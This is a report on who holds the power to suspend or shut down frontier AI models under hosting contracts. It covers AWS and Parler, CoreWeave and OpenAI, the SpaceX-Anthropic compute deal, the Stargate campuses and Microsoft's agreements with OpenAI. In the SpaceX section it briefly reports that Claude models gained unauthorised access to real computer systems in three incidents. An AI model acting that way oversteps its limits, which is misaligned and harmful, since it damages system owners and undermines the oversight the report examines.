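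On 21 January, Judge Barbara Rothstein refused to order AWS to host Parler. Parler had not denied that its users' posts broke the use policy, and a separate clause let AWS suspend or terminate immediately for a breach, so the 30-day period did not protect Parler. She found the evidence of a conspiracy very weak. The interference claim was also unlikely to succeed if AWS had acted within the contract. She rejected the argument that the public interest favoured making AWS host violent content so soon after the riot.

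This was a preliminary ruling on Parler's chances of winning, and the case never went to trial. Parler found another host and came back online in mid-February. In March it dropped the federal case and filed a new one in state court.

The ruling is encouraging for a host that wants to act quickly on terms like AWS's. AWS needed a clear clause, documented violations and notice, and did not have to show that Parler had committed a crime or wait for a government order. Under its 2026 terms, AWS can still suspend a customer immediately, but it usually has to give the customer 30 days to fix the problem before terminating on the same ground.

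The Parler ruling would help CoreWeave little in a dispute with OpenAI. Parler lost largely because its contract allowed what AWS did. By the same reasoning, OpenAI should win, because its contract forbids suspension for a policy breach. The case would also be heard in Manhattan under New York law. A frontier developer couldn't count on recovering as Parler did, because far fewer hosts can take over a training run than a social network.

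### Can a host suspend a model for being dangerous?

None of these contracts mentions dangerous models. In a hypothetical case, a developer's tests show that a new model could help an amateur make a deadly virus, and the developer keeps running it at a rented site with weak safeguards. The developer has broken no law, paid its bills and hurt nobody so far.

AWS would have a fair argument under its standard terms, which let it suspend a use that poses a "security risk" to any third party. The drafters were probably thinking of hacking, but they did not limit the phrase to it. If a court read it narrowly, AWS could still end the contract on 30 days' notice without giving a reason. CoreWeave's public policy bans content that creates a risk "to public safety or health". That phrase appears in a paragraph about violent and abusive content, which weakens the argument, but the policy also lets CoreWeave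 act against uses it doesn't list. The *Acceptable use policy* of Nebius, which also rents out AI machines, lets the company suspend access or delete content without notice for "illegal, harmful or fraudulent activities". Deleting content might destroy evidence that investigators need.

Under the Meta contract, CoreWeave would have to find a policy breach or a threat to its own systems before suspending service, and a model that only gives dangerous advice does not threaten CoreWeave's network. Under the OpenAI contract, it would have to wait for a court, the police or a regulator to act. An informal government request would not be enough, whereas AWS's standard terms let AWS terminate service to comply with "requests of governmental entities". CoreWeave could try to claim force majeure, but it would be hard to call a risk unforeseeable if the developer's own tests had found it.

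The OpenAI contract is unclear about what CoreWeave may do if a model starts attacking CoreWeave's own machines, which is when a host would most want to act. After a security incident, CoreWeave must take "all appropriate steps to minimize harm", in consultation with OpenAI, but security is not among the grounds on which it may suspend service without OpenAI's request. A sensible operator would probably isolate the machines anyway, but it would be taking a financial risk. The contract's cap on damages does not cover wilful misconduct, and OpenAI could argue that a deliberate, unauthorised shutdown was wilful misconduct.

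A developer has good reasons to insist on such terms. The host may misjudge the danger, and a sudden suspension could cut off a service for millions of people. A host that competes with the developer, or wants its chips back, could also use safety as an excuse. A narrower safeguard might meet these concerns, such as allowing a short emergency suspension that an independent expert must review within a day or two. The published OpenAI text has no such provision. If OpenAI's judgement failed, CoreWeave would have no contractual right to stop a dangerous model until a public authority ordered it to.

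### What the public versions leave out

SEC rules let a company redact contract terms that it treats as confidential and considers immaterial to investors. CoreWeave left the suspension clause in its OpenAI contract intact but redacted part of the termination clause, as well as the time allowed to fix breaches, the length of the transition period after termination, the limits on damages, the approved subcontractors and the wording of OpenAI's indemnity. The clauses on damages and remedies still show that the indemnity covers unlawful use and policy breaches.

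The published text of both contracts also lists the exhibits at the end without their contents. These exhibits include the detailed security standards and the agreed use policy. Order forms, which specify the machines and services, take precedence over everything else in both contracts and could change any of these terms. OpenAI also has more than one agreement with CoreWeave. A loan document on Boardroom Alpha refers to a master agreement dated 7 March 2025 and to an amendment whose date CoreWeave withheld.

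Anthropic's hosting contracts are even harder to examine. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) lists the 33 exhibits that Anthropic attached to its October 2026 prospectus filing. They include a chip lease, two office leases and financing agreements with Amazon, Google and Broadcom, but no cloud service agreement. The public can therefore read how Amazon and Google finance Anthropic, with many figures redacted, but not under what conditions either company may switch off Claude.

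Anthropic's deal with SpaceX is public only in outline. Either company can end it on 90 days' notice, according to SpaceX's prospectus as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026). Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, has said SpaceX "might need it back" if computing capacity becomes scarce. Cape Fear Advisors report that SEC staff asked SpaceX in May 2026 what consideration it had given to filing the agreement itself. The 90-day term covers an orderly exit but does not settle whether SpaceX could lawfully shut down the machines Anthropic uses overnight.

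## Anthropic's rented capacity in SpaceX's data centres

SpaceX rents computing capacity to Anthropic and also competes with it. In February 2026, SpaceX acquired xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, along with its Grok models and two very large data centres: Colossus 1, in Memphis, Tennessee, and the newer and larger Colossus 2. SpaceX owns and operates both, so it controls physical access, the power and the hardware when Anthropic runs Claude there.

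### From one site to $120.5 billion

*Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* announced on 6 May 2026 that Anthropic would take all the computing capacity at Colossus 1. The deal gave Anthropic more than 220,000 NVIDIA chips and over 300 megawatts within the month, and Anthropic raised Claude's usage limits the same day as the announcement. The announcement did not include a price, duration or exit terms.

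Earlier in the year Musk had called Anthropic's AI "misanthropic and evil". He approved the lease after meeting the company's senior staff, and wrote that "no one set off my evil detector", according to Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*. He also had spare chips, because xAI had moved its training to Colossus 2. A Chinese news report, 虎嗅网's *SpaceX与Anthropic和谷歌签署超700亿美元算力租赁协议，年化收入达260亿美元* (2026), adds that the mix of chip types at Colossus 1 had made it hard to train Grok there.

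The deal soon expanded beyond a single data centre. On 20 May SpaceX, which was preparing to go public, disclosed that Anthropic would pay it $1.25 billion a month through May 2029. The payments total nearly $45 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 1 June, describes about 325,000 chips across Colossus 1 and Colossus 2.

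By October the companies had signed and amended several agreements. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) quotes the new terms from Anthropic's prospectus. Anthropic may spend up to $120.5 billion over terms that run into 2029. It expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered everything, which should be in December 2026. That is about two and a half times the monthly rate in June.

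### Three years, 180 days or 90?

Musk and the two companies have given several different accounts of how long the deal lasts.

| Date in 2026 | Account | When either side may start the 90 days' notice |
|---|---|---|
| 20 May | SpaceX's first public prospectus | No waiting period given |
| Late May | Musk's posts on X | After 180 days |
| 1 June | SpaceX's amended prospectus | After three months |
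| 26 October | Anthropic's prospectus | From January 2027 for one agreement and March 2027 for the other |

Most of the disagreement over the deal's length comes from confusing its maximum with its minimum. Under the June terms, payments were scheduled through May 2029 if neither party left early. The minimum was three months plus 90 days' notice, or about 180 days, which is probably what Musk meant. Malik (2026), in *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term*, quotes him as saying "180-day lease with 90-day notice mutual cancellation thereafter", which, read literally, would make the minimum about 270 days. The amended prospectus is the better guide because SpaceX is legally answerable to investors for its contents.

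Under the June terms, SpaceX could have taken back its chips by early November 2026. The October terms replaced that exit with later ones, which Cape Fear Advisors put at early April and the end of May 2027 at the earliest. Those dates could fall up to a month later if the initial periods run to the end of January and March. As of early December 2026, neither company can yet give ordinary notice. This is a change from May, when Musk said that SpaceX itself had asked for the short term.

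### Musk's right to reclaim the compute

Shortly after the May announcement, Musk wrote on X that SpaceX would provide compute to AI companies "taking the right steps to ensure it is good for humanity". He added that SpaceX reserved the right to take back the compute "if their AI engages in actions that harm humanity". *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* (Willison, 2026) quotes both statements and calls the second "a new form of supply chain risk for Anthropic".

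Neither company's description of the agreements shows this to be a contract term. Anthropic's announcement doesn't mention it. SpaceX's amended prospectus sets out the price, the 90 days' notice and the ownership of the models, and says SpaceX can reallocate capacity to its "own internal initiatives" if it needs to. That is a commercial reason for taking chips back, and the passage doesn't mention taking them back because of harm. The October terms that Cape Fear Advisors quote contain only the waiting periods and the notice.

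SpaceX has not filed the contracts, so they could still contain such a clause. When SEC staff asked about this in May, SpaceX replied that the agreements were ordinary business and that it did not substantially depend on them. It argued that either side could leave on 90 days' notice and that the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers". A right to end overnight a contract worth $15 billion a year would matter to anyone buying SpaceX shares, so its absence from the prospectus is some evidence that no such right exists. The evidence is weak because hosts can commonly suspend customers who break their use policies, few prospectuses summarise these powers, and Musk may have been describing one of them in grander language.

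The safest reading is that Musk stated an intention and has the physical means to carry it out. We don't know whether he has the legal right. If he doesn't, and SpaceX switched off Anthropic's rented machines this winter, Anthropic would have a good claim for breach of contract.

### Would it make anyone safer?

There is a reasonable case for giving a host this kind of power. CoreWeave's published contract with OpenAI does not let CoreWeave suspend a dangerous model until a public authority orders it to. A right to act on harm would fill that gap, and a host can disconnect machines in minutes. SpaceX may also be more willing to use the power than other hosts. Amazon and Google own shares in Anthropic and gain from its growth, whereas SpaceX has its own model that could use the chips. A company that trains frontier models should also understand a warning about one better than a property fund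 would. Musk questioned Anthropic's staff about safety before he agreed to the lease, a crude version of the customer checks that researchers have proposed for hosts.

Willison presumes that Musk would decide personally what counts as harming humanity, and SpaceX's structure makes that likely. Musk is its chief executive, chief technical officer and chairman, and he controls the election of its directors. Stock exchange rules do not require a company controlled in this way to have a majority of independent directors. Anyone inside SpaceX who thought Musk had misjudged Claude would have little power to overrule him.

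The standard Musk would apply is also vague. He did not explain whether "actions that harm humanity" would include a criminal's use of Claude to write ransomware, or an army's use of it to choose targets. The phrase is too narrow as well, because it refers only to things the AI has done. It would exclude a model that could help an amateur make a virus but that nobody has yet misused, and it would not obviously cover the theft of Claude's weights. A quick shutdown could do the most good in these situations.

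SpaceX would also have trouble getting evidence. Hosts do not normally read what a model writes, so SpaceX would probably learn of any harm from the news or from Anthropic. On 30 July Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, which many hosts' use policies forbid. By October, however, SpaceX had agreed to supply Anthropic with much more compute. Musk may have considered the incidents and thought them too minor to act on, or the right may never have existed outside a post. Anthropic disclosed the incidents itself, and developers would have a reason to disclose less if they could lose their data centres over it.

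Musk did not mention any way to appeal. Anthropic could ask a court to restore the service, as Parler did, but Parler stayed offline while it waited for a ruling and then lost. SpaceX could be running Grok on the chips before a judge considered Anthropic's request.

### A judge who wants the chips

Anyone in Musk's position would have a conflict of interest, however careful their judgment. In late May he promised Anthropic a "reasonable off-ramp" but warned that SpaceX might want the capacity back "if compute gets super tight", according to The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease*. A finding of harm would let SpaceX take the capacity back sooner, without the off-ramp. SpaceX has also signed a merger agreement with Cursor, whose coding software competes with Anthropic's Claude Code, so it has more to gain from Anthropic's difficulties than it did in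 May.

Financial pressure works in both directions, since SpaceX would be reluctant to lose Anthropic's payments. One unnamed customer provided 34.5 per cent of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, or about $5.03 billion, and Bloomberg has reported that the customer is Anthropic. At the full rate of $3.1 billion a month, Anthropic would pay $9.3 billion a quarter.

SpaceX might not lose much revenue by cutting off Anthropic if other developers are waiting for chips. 虎嗅网 reports that Google agreed in June to rent about 110,000 chips from SpaceX for $920 million a month. That is roughly $8,400 a month per chip, against $3,800 under Anthropic's June terms. Google may be getting newer chips, so the gap may overstate what SpaceX could earn by replacing Anthropic. Still, in a shortage SpaceX could cut off a competitor, keep most of the revenue and call this a safety decision, and outsiders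 would find it very hard to tell whether safety was the reason.

Taking back the chips would also be a poor way to stop Claude. Anthropic runs its models at Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well, so a harmful model could keep running there. Anthropic would, however, lose a lot of capacity. Cape Fear Advisors report that short-term compute cost Anthropic $5.0 billion in the third quarter, out of a total of $9.9 billion for compute and infrastructure. Anthropic does not name the supplier, though the sum is close to what SpaceX received from its largest customer. Anthropic said in May that Colossus 1 would serve Pro and Max subscribers, so they would be affected first, regardless of what the model had done or who had asked it to. A sudden withdrawal would do more for safety if the danger came from a training run at Colossus, since Anthropic could not easily find that many connected chips elsewhere.

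### Ordinary notice

Once the initial periods end, SpaceX can end the deal on 90 days' notice without giving a reason, so it doesn't need to prove harm if it is prepared to wait. The companies would have nothing to argue about in court, and Anthropic would have time to move its work. If Musk gradually lost confidence in how Anthropic was run, giving notice would be the fairer way to act on it. The threat of notice also gives SpaceX some influence without a shutdown, because it could persuade Anthropic to tighten its safeguards, though it could equally persuade Anthropic to pay more. Musk has said that SpaceX might renew the deal at a higher price, a lower one or not at all.

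Notice is almost useless in an emergency, because a model that was attacking other computers could continue for three months. Anyone who discovered the problem today would have to wait until April at the earliest. Replacement capacity may also be slow to arrive. Anthropic has $213.8 billion of commitments that are conditional or open to termination, and it expects to pay only about $4.3 billion of that by the end of September 2027. If it left in the spring, it would therefore leave before most of that capacity arrived, and SpaceX would know how badly it needed to stay.

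A short emergency suspension, subject to quick review by an independent expert, would work better here too. But a host that competes with its tenant should not be able to use the idle chips itself or rent them to anyone else until the expert has ruled. SpaceX could then still act in a real emergency, but it would lose money on every hour of a false alarm.

### Claude's weights in a rival's building

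SpaceX's prospectus states that Anthropic keeps ownership of its models and data and the intellectual property rights in them. These rights would help Anthropic in court after a theft, but they would not stop a technician from copying the weights. The prospectus's summary of the agreements does not mention encryption, confidential computing, staff vetting or outside audits, though the unpublished contracts may well cover all of them.

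Anthropic rented all of Colossus 1's computing capacity, so its jobs there should not have to share machines with Grok, although SpaceX still runs the building. At Colossus 2, SpaceX was training Grok 5 when it filed the June prospectus. The summary does not show whether the two companies' machines there share halls, network switches or administrators. If they share switches, a mistake or intrusion on one company's side could affect the other, and disconnecting one in an emergency could interrupt both.

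Anthropic has particular reason to care about the answers because xAI, according to 虎嗅网, spent months training a coding model on Claude's outputs, a practice known as distillation. After Anthropic cut off xAI's access, xAI engineers reportedly kept using Claude through personal accounts and an intermediary called Blackbox AI, most recently in mid-May 2026, about a week after Anthropic announced the lease. The engineers were using Claude as customers do, and the report does not suggest that anyone at SpaceX has accessed Claude's weights. But the weights would give a competitor far more than distillation can, and they are now on SpaceX's machines whenever Claude runs there.

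A host learns a good deal about its tenant even without opening any files. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft may "gain insight" into its business and its need for compute, as Forlini reports, and the same reasoning applies to SpaceX. This complicates asking hosts to watch for undeclared training runs. The power readings that would reveal such a run to a regulator would also show Grok's developers when Anthropic had started training its next model. It would be better for someone other than SpaceX to monitor power use at Colossus.

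## Stargate and the leased campuses in the United States

SpaceX owns and runs the Colossus data centres, so Anthropic deals with one company there. OpenAI's American campuses involve landowners, developers, cloud companies, lenders and guarantors. Most are called Stargate, which began as a plan for a single company.

### The company that hired nobody

Donald Trump announced Stargate in January 2025 as a $500 billion project. OpenAI's *Announcing the Stargate Project* lists the first shareholders as OpenAI, Oracle, the Japanese investment group SoftBank and the Abu Dhabi investment company MGX. SoftBank had "financial responsibility" and OpenAI "operational responsibility". On the day of the announcement, Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's computing.

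On paper, the arrangement made safety simple because OpenAI would have run the buildings that held its models, so the company with the most to lose from a theft would also have chosen the guards. But the announcement did not define operational and financial responsibility, which are hard to separate because whoever pays for a campus expects a say in who builds it and what happens if the tenant leaves.

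The partners soon disagreed over their roles. More than a year after the announcement, the venture had hired no staff and was not developing any data centres, according to The Decoder's *Stargate's $500 billion AI infrastructure project reportedly stalls over unresolved disputes*, which relays reporting by The Information. OpenAI had tried to build its own data centres, but lenders would not finance a company with heavy losses and an unproven business model. OpenAI then made separate deals with Oracle and SoftBank. All three companies declined to comment.

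OpenAI's deal with SoftBank was a compromise over a site in Milam County, Texas. SB Energy, a SoftBank company, develops and owns the campus, while OpenAI controls its design and leases it long term. OpenAI (2026) announced the 1.2-gigawatt lease in January and named SB Energy as the operator. OpenAI and SoftBank each invested $500 million in SB Energy.

OpenAI therefore kept control of the design but gave up the day-to-day running of the building. The design affects security because it determines where the locked doors are and whether an operator can cut power to one hall without affecting the others. The operator, however, hires the people who go through those doors. The lenders presumably turned OpenAI down because they were concerned about repayment, but their refusal helped put another company's staff in charge of the building.

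Stargate survived as a brand. SoftBank Group's *OpenAI, Oracle, and SoftBank expand Stargate with five new AI data center* (2025) calls it "OpenAI's overarching AI infrastructure platform" and includes CoreWeave's projects in it. Stargate UAE, in the Gulf, also uses the name. A regulator that wanted to stop a job at a Stargate site would first have to find out which companies ran the site.

### Abilene and Ohio, layer by layer

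The flagship campus in Abilene, Texas, has eight buildings and about 1.2 gigawatts of planned power. The much larger Ohio campus, which OpenAI agreed to lease in August 2026, has a different structure.

| Layer | Abilene, Texas | Pike County, Ohio |
|---|---|---|
| Land | Lancium, an energy company | Part private, part controlled by the US Department of Energy |
| Buildings | A venture of the developer Crusoe and two investment firms, Blue Owl and Primary Digital Infrastructure | SB Energy |
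| Chips | Oracle buys them from NVIDIA | NVIDIA supplies them; the companies have not announced who will own them |
| Running the machines | Oracle | Probably OpenAI, in a building that SB Energy runs |
| Workload | OpenAI | OpenAI |

At Abilene, Oracle leases the buildings, fills them with chips and sells the computing to OpenAI. S&P Global (2025) named Oracle as the operator. Oracle can therefore withdraw a server or block an account, while Crusoe, which developed the buildings, is closer to the power and cooling. If OpenAI wants stricter vetting of the buildings' technicians, Oracle has to get Crusoe to agree. Crusoe would probably report a break-in to Oracle, which would then tell OpenAI.

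In the Ohio deal, OpenAI leases capacity from SB Energy without Oracle as an intermediary. The 20-year lease covers about 8 gigawatts for computing equipment, and OpenAI starts paying only as SB Energy completes the capacity (OpenAI, 2026). The 10 gigawatts often cited in news reports is the site's planned power generation. The first 800 megawatts should arrive in 2028 and construction should continue until 2032, subject to permits and financing. In November 2026, SB Energy had not started building the Ohio data centres and had none operating anywhere, according to Quartr's *SB Energy (SBE) investor relations material* (2026).

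OpenAI and NVIDIA name different operators for the site. OpenAI's announcement says that SB Energy will "build, own, and operate the data center", while NVIDIA's *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence* says that OpenAI "will build and operate a world-class AI factory" there. They are probably describing different layers of the facility. According to Quartr's summary of SB Energy's filing, SB Energy supplies everything up to and including the racks, and customers bring the servers and chips. OpenAI's servers would therefore sit in SB Energy's racks, and OpenAI's security would depend on who may open those racks, for example to replace a failed disk.

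NVIDIA will be the exclusive supplier of computing equipment in Ohio, with limited exceptions that it has not described. Reuters' *OpenAI eyes SB Energy data center for 'Jalapeno' AI chips* (2026) reports that OpenAI is also in talks to install about 300 megawatts of its own Jalapeno chips in a building leased from SB Energy. Using its own chips would reduce OpenAI's dependence on NVIDIA, but it could also make outside checks harder. If OpenAI held the chips' signing keys, a regulator that asked for an attestation (a signed report of what a chip is running) would have to rely on the company it was checking.

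### Who gets what if the tenant stops paying

For each campus, a developer usually sets up a special-purpose company that owns the buildings and borrows the money to construct them. Lenders then have a claim on that campus and its rent, but normally can't pursue the parent company's other assets. In return, they typically take a mortgage on the buildings, a pledge of the company's shares and step-in rights over its contracts, so that they can take control if things go wrong.

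Lenders also care about the tenant's credit, and they may want a richer company to back the lease if the tenant is a young company with large losses. NVIDIA does this for the first 4.25 gigawatts in Ohio, up to a total of $105 billion.

NVIDIA's guarantee applies if OpenAI misses its lease payments, or becomes insolvent and defaults on the lease. According to State of AI's *Nvidia Just Guaranteed $105 Billion of OpenAI's Rent* (2026), NVIDIA can then take over the lease, require SB Energy to look for another tenant, start a sale, let the lease end, or wait for up to a year while covering certain project costs. If a new lease or a sale brings in less than a guaranteed minimum, NVIDIA pays the difference. The actual minimums are not public, but if the minimum for some of the buildings were $40 billion and a new tenant's lease were worth $25 billion, NVIDIA would pay SB Energy $15 billion, and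 SB Energy's lenders would have first call on that money.

OpenAI has promised to repay whatever NVIDIA pays, but according to State of AI, it would owe this money just when it had failed to pay its rent. The same article notes that a failure at OpenAI could coincide with weak demand from other developers, which would make the campus hard to lease. NVIDIA's obligations end early if OpenAI earns a satisfactory credit rating. If NVIDIA chooses not to extend its guarantee to the remaining capacity, OpenAI must find another guarantor, according to SiliconANGLE's *SoftBank's SB Energy AI infrastructure unit files to go public* (2026).

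Google has taken on a similar role for Anthropic in Hawesville, Kentucky, where the developer TeraWulf is preparing three buildings on an old aluminium smelter site. As in the Anthropic Direct plan, Anthropic leases the space itself. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Whoever Cosigns AI's Rent Will Own Its Slowdown*, the leases run for 20 years, cover about 401 megawatts and total roughly $19 billion. In November 2026 Google agreed to back Anthropic's lease obligations so that TeraWulf could borrow against them. If Anthropic defaults, TeraWulf can collect from Google, which protects TeraWulf's lenders.

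Google's benefit is harder to value. Brinsa argues that such a guarantee can also secure rights to the capacity, and the agreement links Google's support to its chips. For the first six years of coverage, Google cannot withdraw from a lease while its chips in the building can draw at least half the power reserved for Anthropic's equipment. Anthropic might therefore weaken the guarantee on its building if it lost confidence in the security of Google's chips and replaced most of them.

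Meta is both the tenant and the guarantor at Hyperion, its campus in Louisiana. Funds managed by Blue Owl own 80 per cent of the joint venture that owns the campus, and Meta owns 20 per cent. A special-purpose company called Beignet Investor raised most of the money by selling bonds. Meta's first lease term is four years, with options to extend, but Meta guarantees the campus's value for the first 16 years of operation. If Meta leaves and the campus is worth less than the guaranteed amount, Meta pays the venture the shortfall, up to a cap. The venture keeps the buildings and can look for another tenant, and the bondholders' repayment depends on what the venture collects.

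Hyperion has the most divided formal ownership of the three, but its safety arrangements may be the simplest. Meta both rents and runs the campus, so Blue Owl's share should make little difference to who guards the models as long as Meta stays.

### When a lender takes over

If SB Energy defaulted on a loan while OpenAI was still paying rent, the lenders would take over the company that owns the buildings. They would probably let OpenAI stay, because its rent would be the most valuable thing they had acquired, and because large tenants usually insist on an agreement that protects their lease if the landlord defaults.

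The lenders could still replace the operator, and new guards and technicians would then have access to racks that hold model weights. OpenAI would need the right to vet the new operator, and the lenders would have to accept that right before making the loan. Otherwise they could choose a firm for its price or speed. The Ohio lease is not public. In August SB Energy still had to raise most of the money for the campus, so there was time to include such a clause.

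A failure of the developer would be more dangerous. One lender might have a claim on the building and another on the chips, while the disks in the same racks held the model weights. Properly encrypted disks would be of little use to a thief without the keys, but somebody would still have to control the keys while staff were leaving and the company was running out of money. The weights might also be the developer's most valuable asset, and its creditors would want to sell them. A buyer could then offer the model without its former safeguards.

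If a landlord's lender took over a data center, its guards might decide who could remove the disks, even though the lender would not own the model weights on them. A sensible contract would require an independent firm to secure or wipe every disk before anyone removed equipment or leased the hall again. Public accounts of NVIDIA's guarantee cover its financial terms but don't mention the tenant's data.

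Lenders have the most influence before they lend. They routinely ask for insurance and environmental reports, and could also ask for an outside security audit. They have some reason to, since a stolen model or a serious accident could ruin the tenant that pays them. But they also want the rent to continue, so they are unlikely to support a shutdown.

### Paying rent through a pause

A developer that stops training because a model has failed its safety tests will usually still owe the rent. Latitude Media's *Under the hood of SB Energy's IPO filing* (2026) reports that SB Energy has $430 billion of contracted data centre business, and Quartr's summary puts its contracted capacity at 8.8 gigawatts. If Ohio's share is proportional to its 8 gigawatts and spread evenly over 20 years, a rough estimate of the rent there is about $19.5 billion a year, or $1.6 billion a month. The Kentucky leases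 work out at nearly the same rate per megawatt. These figures exclude the chips, and NVIDIA estimates that each generation of its systems in Ohio could cost $150 billion to $200 billion.

Rent on the finished campus would thus come to about $4.9 billion over a three-month pause. OpenAI would owe that money whether it paused or not. Pausing itself would mean losing revenue and progress, though OpenAI could limit the lost revenue by using the chips to serve existing models. Still, heavy fixed payments limit how long a developer can afford to wait, especially if it was counting on revenue from the paused model to make them.

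If OpenAI paused training for so long that it missed payments, NVIDIA could take over the lease or have SB Energy find a new tenant. The new tenant might be another AI developer that didn't intend to pause. In that case, OpenAI would have given up a very large cluster to a competitor, and the total amount of frontier training might not fall.

OpenAI generally owes CoreWeave nothing during a suspension, but a landlord that has delivered a working building normally expects rent whatever the tenant does inside. The parties in Ohio have not said whether OpenAI would owe rent if a government ordered it to shut down.

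OpenAI and SB Energy could agree to defer the rent during a stop that a regulator had ordered or an independent expert had approved. SB Energy's lenders would want someone else to cover the payments owed to them in the meantime. NVIDIA's guarantee already allows something similar, since NVIDIA may wait for up to a year and cover certain costs before it pursues another remedy. But that option is available only after OpenAI has defaulted, which is a bad time to start planning a careful pause. NVIDIA would also be paying to keep its customer's chips idle, and might well refuse unless it had promised in advance.

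### Control of the power and the doors

As the operator in Ohio, SB Energy will have the usual coarse controls over physical access, power and cooling. It could reliably carry out another party's order to stop if it knew who had the authority to give one and the order identified the right machines.

SB Energy is unlikely to act on its own. It describes itself as "substantially dependent on OpenAI", according to SiliconANGLE, and OpenAI holds $5.5 billion worth of warrants, or rights to buy shares, in the company.

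The operator may do more for safety through its everyday work. It can check staff backgrounds, keep visitor logs, escort repair crews and report missing disks, all of which make model weights harder to steal. SB Energy began as a solar power developer and has yet to run a data centre, so OpenAI would be wise to test these routines before it puts a frontier model there.

Local government has some influence too, but Pike County has an interest in keeping the campus busy. Its proposed terms from November include payments of about $5.4 million a year for each operating building in place of property tax, or about $92 million a year if SB Energy builds all 17 (Pike County, 2026).

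The federal government has a better opportunity to set safety terms because it controls part of the land. Latitude Media reports that it will also own the 9.2-gigawatt gas plant beside the campus, which SoftBank affiliate SB Energy is developing. Shutting down the plant would be a crude way to stop a model, and owning it would not necessarily give officials the legal right to shut it down. But the Department of Energy could make the use of its land conditional on a security standard, prompt reports of serious incidents and a named person at the site who must carry out a lawful order to stop. Those terms would be easier to obtain before SB Energy builds than after OpenAI has moved in.

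## The agreements between Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud supplier before the Stargate campuses and remains its main one. It is also a major shareholder and holds a licence to OpenAI's models. Because of the licence, Microsoft can not only stop a model but also release one in its own products, which an ordinary host cannot do.

### From exclusive supplier to one host among several

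The partnership began in 2019, when Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI, and by 2023 Microsoft had invested about $13 billion. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified in May 2026 that the company could not afford to build one supercomputer for itself and another for OpenAI. According to GeekWire, he said that giving scarce machines to OpenAI meant taking "a massive dependency" on it, so he wanted access to whatever OpenAI invented with them.

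In its charter, OpenAI promised that if another developer came close to safely building artificial general intelligence (AGI), OpenAI would stop competing with it and help. Dario Amodei, who then worked at OpenAI and now runs Anthropic, made this promise his main safety demand during the 2019 negotiations with Microsoft. As the deal closed, he found that Microsoft could veto any such merger, according to Tech Brew's summary of an investigation by The New Yorker. Microsoft had an obvious reason to use that veto, since it had just paid for a stake in OpenAI.

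The companies have since rewritten their agreement several times.

| | Before January 2025 | From January 2025 | From October 2025 | Since April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New computing capacity | Microsoft only | Microsoft has first refusal | Any supplier | Any supplier |
| Selling direct access to models | Azure, Microsoft's cloud, only | Azure only | Azure only until AGI, with exceptions | Any cloud, but Azure first |
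| Microsoft's licence | Technology developed before AGI | Runs through 2030 | Exclusive until AGI; models and products through 2032 | Non-exclusive; models and products through 2032 |
| Who decides whether AGI has arrived | OpenAI's board | OpenAI's board | OpenAI, then an expert panel | Payments no longer depend on it |

Microsoft had a right of first refusal on OpenAI's new capacity, so OpenAI could buy from a competitor only if Microsoft declined to supply it. Microsoft (2025) announced in January that it had approved OpenAI's plans to build extra capacity, mainly for research and training. It gave up the right of first refusal that October, when OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. Microsoft (2025) valued its stake in OpenAI's new public benefit corporation at about $135 billion, or roughly 27 per cent.

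Microsoft's remaining exclusivity lasted six more months. In February 2026, OpenAI announced a partnership with Amazon. Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, and OpenAI planned to use 2 gigawatts of Amazon's own chips. Microsoft insisted in a joint statement with OpenAI that Azure was still the only host for "stateless" access to the models, in which the system keeps no memory between requests. According to the advisory firm Directions on Microsoft (2026), Microsoft hinted at a dispute over the Amazon deal but took no legal action. On 27 April, Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI could sell all its products through any cloud provider.

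### Who could declare AGI

OpenAI's charter describes AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The original agreements excluded such systems from Microsoft's licence, and only OpenAI's board could declare that AGI had been reached, as TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* explains. These terms were meant to keep the most powerful technology out of an investor's hands. However, the board had a reason to declare AGI, because doing so would free OpenAI from its largest backer, and Microsoft had just as strong a reason to deny that AGI had arrived.

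The Information reported in 2024 that Microsoft and OpenAI had privately agreed to define AGI as a system that could generate about $100 billion in profits. This definition would be easier to check than one based on intelligence, but it would be a poor measure of danger, because a model could help someone make a virus before generating any profit.

The October 2025 agreement added a requirement that an independent panel of experts verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. Microsoft's announcement did not name the experts, say who would choose them or give the definition of AGI they would apply. If the panel verified the declaration, Microsoft would lose its exclusive rights, its share of OpenAI's revenue and its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods. The rights to research methods would expire in 2030 even without a verified declaration. Microsoft would keep its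 licence to models and products, including those developed after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails".

Control of a particular model could have depended on both the panel's verdict and OpenAI's plans for the model. If OpenAI had trained a powerful model in early 2026 and kept it for its own researchers, the October terms would have counted it as research because it was intended only for internal use. Microsoft would have had rights to it until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first. If the panel had verified AGI before 2030, OpenAI would have had sole control of the model. If OpenAI had planned to sell the same model, Microsoft's rights would have lasted through 2032 whatever the panel decided. Losing those legal rights would not in itself have erased any copy on Microsoft's machines.

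The October terms also restricted what Microsoft could build. If Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to develop AGI before anyone had declared AGI, the models would be "subject to compute thresholds". This is a rare commercial contract that ties restrictions to the size of a training run, though the announcement put the thresholds well above the largest runs of the time. Microsoft would have trained on its own machines, so OpenAI would have needed access to Microsoft's records to check compliance.

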